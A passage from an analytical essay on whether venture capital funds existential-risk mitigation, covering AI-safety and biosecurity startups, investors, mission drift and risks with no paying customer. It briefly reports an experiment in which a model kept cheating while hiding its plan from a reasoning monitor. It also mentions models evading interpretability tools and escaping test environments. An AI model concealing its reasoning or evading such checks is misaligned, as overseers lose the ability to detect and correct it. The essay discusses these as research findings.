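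The bias could matter a good deal for impact investors. Sustainable funds hold about $4 trillion, or 7% of all money under management, according to figures cited by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues. If 1% of that went to companies that reduce existential risk, they would receive $40 billion, more than 20 times what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026. That is an upper limit on what a better sense of scale could achieve, because most of these funds buy existing shares on the stock market, and the money goes to other investors rather than to young companies.

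Customers who buy protection for themselves don't need to care about billions of strangers, though they can wrongly ignore a small risk to their own lives. Officials and donors are more exposed to the bias because they choose between programmes that help very different numbers of people. A health minister who feels as strongly about a disease that kills hundreds as about one that could kill millions may split even a large budget badly.

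Some donors do not have this bias. Much of the money for AI safety comes from a few very rich people whose advisers compare causes by how much good each dollar does. A cause can therefore get a lot of money from a small number of people who care about scale, even if most of the public gives it nothing.

None of these experiments tested professional venture investors on extinction. The Dutch and German participants were investing €1,000 of someone else's money in climate funds, and Schubert's and Coleman's participants were members of the public who had nothing to invest. The *Stage 1 Registered Report* on collective decisions under extinction risk sets out a plan to compare how people take such risks alone and in groups, but has no results yet. A fairly simple direct test would be to show venture capitalists pairs of business plans with identical finances, one for preventing a local outbreak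 and the other for preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone, and see which founders they agree to meet.

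## Companies that found paying customers for prevention

Some venture investors back companies whose founders want to prevent catastrophes. These companies are the best evidence against the idea that private money avoids existential-risk mitigation. Most sell products that solve a problem customers have now, and their founders hope that the products, or the research behind them, will also reduce a much larger risk.

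### Goodfire

Goodfire, a San Francisco company, makes interpretability tools, which examine an AI model's internal computations. It has raised $207 million in three rounds. Lightspeed, a large venture firm, led the $7 million first round (Deng, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, 2024). Menlo Ventures led the $50 million second round, which included Anthropic (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). In February 2026, B Capital led a $150 million round that valued the company at $1.25 billion.

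Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two uses for the company's tools. Customers can find and change the parts of a model that cause unwanted behaviour. In one project, Goodfire retrained a language model using what it found inside the model, and halved how often the model made things up. Customers can also search a model for patterns that scientists have missed. Goodfire examined a biological model from the company Prima Mente and found a new class of possible signs of Alzheimer's disease. It also works with Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group.

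A hospital that uses these tools gets a more reliable model. The same methods might one day help prevent a catastrophe by showing whether a model has a hidden goal, or how it would behave in a situation that nobody can stage as a test. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, thinks the danger is real, and PYMNTS's *Goodfire Raises $150 Million to Better Understand AI* quotes him as calling the current way of developing AI "quite reckless".

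For investors in the last round to earn the 15-fold return over ten years that venture investors typically require, Goodfire would have to be worth nearly $19 billion. Late investors often accept a lower return, because the company has already survived its riskiest years. At seven times revenue, a $19 billion valuation would require sales of about $2.7 billion a year. That is more than donors expect to give to all of AI safety in 2026, so Goodfire couldn't reach those sales by selling only to people who worry about extinction.

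### Other companies in AI safety and biosecurity

Three other companies have announced smaller sums:

| Company | What it sells | Intended customers | Funding announced in 2025 | Investors include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Tests of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks | AI developers | $80m | Sequoia, Redpoint |
| AI Underwriting Company | Safety standards, audits and insurance for AI agents | Businesses that sell or use agents | $15m | Nat Friedman's fund NFDG, Emergence Capital |
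| Valthos | Software that identifies biological threats and helps to update treatments | Governments and drug companies | $30m | OpenAI's startup fund, Founders Fund, Lux Capital |

Irregular builds simulated computer networks and has AI models attack or defend them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used its results to judge how dangerous a new model was. This work relates fairly directly to catastrophic risk, since a model that can break into a well-defended network might also be able to escape from its developer's computers. Irregular's customers are also the companies that create the risk, so at least some of them buy protection. But the tests only measure the danger, and the developer still decides how to respond.

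The AI Underwriting Company gives businesses more confidence in AI agents by setting standards that an agent must meet before the company will insure it. As with other insurers, its products suit accidents of moderate size. They could reduce larger risks if developers had to adopt better controls to qualify for coverage.

Lucid Computing sells cryptographic proof of where an AI model is running. A bank might want this because the law requires it to keep customers' data in one country. A government could use similar technology to check whether anyone had smuggled AI chips abroad, or whether another country was keeping an agreement to limit AI development. Banks are better customers for now because no such agreement exists yet.

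Chimera Cybersecurity, which protects small businesses from digital attacks, has a much weaker link to existential risk. Preventing an attack on a dentist's office is worth paying for, but it hardly affects humanity's chances of survival. Investors who count all such companies as AI safety will overestimate how much private money goes to existential-risk mitigation.

Like Valthos, the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio has money from OpenAI, which led its $15 million round in November 2025. Red Queen Bio designs defences against biological threats that AI might help people create. Companies rarely pay for protection against harm their own products might do to strangers. The sum is small for OpenAI, and unlike with a donation, OpenAI gets shares in return.

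Demand for biosecurity companies' services still falls sharply after a crisis. Ginkgo Bioworks, a listed biotechnology company, tests samples from air travellers for new viruses on behalf of the American government. During the COVID-19 pandemic it also ran testing programmes for schools. Its biosecurity revenue was about $334 million in 2022, $108 million in 2023 and $53 million in 2024. The school tests brought in most of the money, but the airport programme is closer to existential-risk mitigation because it can detect a pathogen that nobody has seen before.

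### How a paying product can support one that does not pay

A product for ordinary customers can make it much cheaper to develop one that few people would buy. Suppose a tool that stops chatbots from inventing facts costs $1 million to develop and brings in $2 million from banks. A tool that catches models with hidden goals also costs $1 million but brings in only $200,000, because few customers worry about hidden goals. A company that made only the second tool would lose $800,000.

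If both tools rely on the same $700,000 of research, a company that has built the first can add the second for $300,000 and lose only $100,000. A founder who cares about the risk might accept that loss, or a donor might cover it. But investors who care only about profit would still object, so sharing research only partly closes the gap between social value and private return.

According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company does its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It is setting up a separate fund for giving that would fit less easily into a business, such as large donations to charities.

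### Who invests, and what they want back

Only investors who expect a full market return contradict the thesis directly. An investor who knowingly accepts less is acting partly as a donor, and nobody disputes that donors pay for prevention.

Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund has backed Lucid, Chimera and the AI Underwriting Company, as well as companies working on biological threats. Ralston, a former president of the startup programme Y Combinator, writes in *How profits can drive AI safety* that investors in safety companies are "chasing returns" and that any benefit to the rest of the industry is a side effect. The fund makes small, early investments. When it opened in 2025, its standard cheque was $100,000, which might pay one engineer for several months.

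Juniper Ventures also specialises in companies that make AI safe and secure, and invested in Goodfire's first and third funding rounds. Its 2024 report forecast that sales of technology for testing, monitoring and securing AI would reach $276 billion a year by 2030, more than 200 times the market needed by the $200 million fund in the earlier example. But Juniper benefits if other investors believe the forecast, and much of the $276 billion would come from ordinary security software.

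Specialist funds remain few and small. ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* gives the example of Mozilla Ventures, a $35 million fund for safe and inclusive AI that has made about 55 investments. Its aims are much broader than preventing catastrophes, yet it is less than a quarter the size of Goodfire's last funding round.

Jaan Tallinn, whose donations pay for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's work, invests through Metaplanet, a firm that looks for technology that will benefit humanity in the long run. It tends to avoid well-known risks that already attract plenty of money, and it also makes grants to projects that could never repay an investor. Tallinn is investing his own fortune, so he has no outside investors to answer to if returns are low, but some of his investments have done extremely well. He was an early investor in the AI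 company DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million.

Outsiders can't see what return an investor expects, but they can see who else invested in the same round, normally at the same price per share. When Lightspeed and Juniper both bought into Goodfire, the price therefore had to be acceptable to Lightspeed, which invests in companies of every kind. The same reasoning applies to Irregular, because Sequoia, which made a fortune from Google, helped to lead its round. Red Queen Bio is harder to judge because OpenAI, which invested in it, would gain from better defences against engineered viruses even if the shares did badly. Those defences would make it safer for OpenAI to release more capable models.

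These rounds show that ordinary investors will fund existential-risk mitigation when it comes with a product they expect customers to buy, but not that they will pay extra for the mitigation. Sequoia would probably have valued Irregular about the same if the company's tests prevented only everyday cyberattacks. The amounts are also tiny compared with funding in the rest of the industry. Goodfire's $150 million was about 0.035% of the venture capital that American AI companies raised in the first nine months of 2026.

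### Coefficient Giving's shares

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, also invests in companies. In October 2026 it announced that it will immediately give any shares it receives in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets, though it may choose a different recipient later. Grants will remain its main way of funding work in these fields, according to Manifund, but it expects its investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

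The policy is meant to avoid a conflict of interest. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that some of the most important safety work happens in companies, but that Coefficient wants its work on AI policy to be credibly independent. For example, if it owned part of a company that screens DNA orders and also funded campaigners for compulsory screening, opponents could say it was campaigning for its own profit. Under the new policy, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money, will keep a stake.

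These investments are weak evidence that the market rewards prevention. Suppose Coefficient pays $10 million for shares that an ordinary investor would value at $6 million. It has in effect given the company $4 million and the malaria charity $6 million. If the shares are worth $10 million, an ordinary investor might have bought them, and Coefficient's money may have made little difference to the company. The investments do the most for prevention when Coefficient somewhat overpays, or when other investors have overlooked a good deal.

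Giving the shares away could also put a company's prevention work at risk, because the malaria charity needs money for nets and has no particular reason to care about AI or DNA screening. If a large company offered a high price for a screening business and planned to close it, the charity would have good reason to accept. Coefficient could guard against this when it negotiates an investment, for instance by giving the shares' voting rights to someone else.

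### The argument for more safety startups

Ralston thinks donations and regulation alone can't expand safety work enough, so it has to become part of the ordinary economy. He compares AI with air travel, which about five billion passengers a year trust because engineers spent decades making it safe. In his view, safety and progress support each other, and companies that sell safety will grow along with AI. But air travel became safer partly through investigations of crashes, which would be impossible after an extinction.

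Other supporters of safety startups argue that customers show founders whether anyone needs their work. A grant-funded research group can spend years on a method nobody needs, while a company finds out within months because customers leave. This feedback is useful when a product has a clear job, such as keeping a chatbot from deleting files, but less useful for extinction risk, because customers can't tell whether a product reduces it.

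Companies can also raise far more than donors are likely to provide, and their success can create new donors. Anthropic is the obvious example. Its first investors included a few people who worried about AI, such as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Its founders have now promised to give away shares worth more than $100 billion, and some of that will probably pay for safety research that no customer would buy.

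Supporters also expect large AI developers to buy small safety companies for their staff and inventions once the developers urgently need help controlling their models. Investors could then get their money back without waiting for a mass market. But the prospect of a sale would also give a startup a reason to keep its discoveries secret so it has something to sell, although a safety technique does the most good if every developer can use it.

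### How companies drift

Investors can change what a company does even if they like its mission. Suppose a DNA-screening company has two possible plans. A careful plan gives it a 50% chance of becoming a steady business worth $60 million. An ambitious plan, to become a general software supplier for laboratories, gives it a 3% chance of being worth $1.3 billion and otherwise destroys it. The careful plan is worth $30 million on average and the ambitious one $39 million, so a venture fund with many other investments will prefer the ambitious plan. But that plan cuts the screening service's chance of survival from 50% to at most 3%.

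Paying customers can also draw a company away from its original problem. Conjecture, a London startup, began in 2022 to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. By 2023, it was also selling transcription software. Such a product can fund research, but it also takes engineers' time away from alignment.

Some companies change because somebody buys them. Two networking companies bought AI-security startups this way: Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, which tested AI systems, in 2024, and F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI for $180 million in 2025. Both startups already sold security to businesses, so the acquisitions did not obviously change their purpose. But the new owners' customers want to protect company software, so the products are now likely to be good at that.

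DeepMind is a clearer warning that founders who sell their company may keep the laboratory and their salaries but lose the final say over how the owner uses their work. Some of its founders took the dangers of advanced AI seriously. After Google bought the company in 2014, the founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal.

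Anthropic is the most disputed case. People who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded it to research how to make large models reliable, and it now sells some of the most capable models available. Critics say it has sped up the race it was supposed to make safer. Its defenders reply that researchers need access to dangerous models to study them, and that a less careful company would otherwise take its place. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling on all developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

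These cases don't show how often companies drift from their purpose, because people remember the famous ones and forget those that quietly kept to their purpose or closed. They do show that good intentions at the start are not enough. One common remedy is to register as a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic did, which legally requires directors to consider a stated purpose as well as profit. This protects directors who turn down a profitable but harmful plan, but it does less to restrain those who accept one, because in Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose.

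### Safety products that speed up AI

A safety product can also increase the danger it is supposed to reduce. Suppose a monitoring tool halves the chance that any one AI agent causes a disaster, and companies are reassured enough to use three times as many agents. The total risk rises by 50%. Ralston and his critics largely agree that safety products will speed up AI adoption. Ralston considers this a benefit, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would find it harmful.

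The problem can arise within a single product, as it does at Goodfire. A method that lets engineers see why training goes wrong could make models safer, more capable, or both. Goodfire is putting more effort into training models, and has invited customers who want custom "frontier models", which are among the most advanced.

Training a model with the same tools that people use to check it could also make those tools less reliable. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down. A model trained against an interpretability tool might likewise learn to evade detection by the tool. Goodfire's methods work on internal computations, which may be harder to disguise than written reasoning, so the risk is more a reason to test the methods carefully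 than to abandon them.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a product improves safety and how much it speeds up AI development. One supporter of safety startups guessed in 2024 that when safety-minded people hold back from such work, they slow AI's progress by at most 5% but cut progress on safety roughly in half. If that is right, holding back does more harm than good, though the first figure is more plausible for a small startup than for a company like Anthropic. Many researchers seem to share the general view. In a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of making AI more capable.

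### Risks without a company

Ralston concedes that profit is unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, including AI systems that escape human control and governments that use surveillance to stay in power forever. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving asks founders to take on AI safety problems "that no one owns" and is willing to fund the work with grants, which suggests that companies were not already rushing to fill these gaps.

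Protection against a permanent dictatorship is particularly hard to sell. The richest customer for surveillance technology is often the government that people need protection from. Companies can sell encrypted messaging to individuals, but a government determined to stay in power can ban it, and the people who would benefit most may be unable to pay for it safely.

Inspections between AI developers also lack a natural customer, because the developer being inspected would have to show a competitor its secrets, and much of the benefit would go to the public. An inspector from a rival company might notice a weakness that the developer's own staff had missed, such as a way for a model to escape from its test environment. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million to start such inspections, with at least $5 million from Tallinn.

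Some research is too early to be a product. The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI systems that would let people correct or shut them down. More than 100 people applied to its first round, and it gave eight of them a total of $132,000. A business presumably wants its AI agents to accept a shutdown order, but today's agents usually do, so the business has little reason to pay for a method that would still work on a system far more capable than any person.

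Outside AI, companies build parts of NASA's asteroid telescope, but as contractors to a government that has already decided to pay. No company sells a lower chance of nuclear war. Companies can sell early-warning radar or a secure telephone line between two capitals, which may help prevent an accidental war, but they can't control whether the two governments trust each other.
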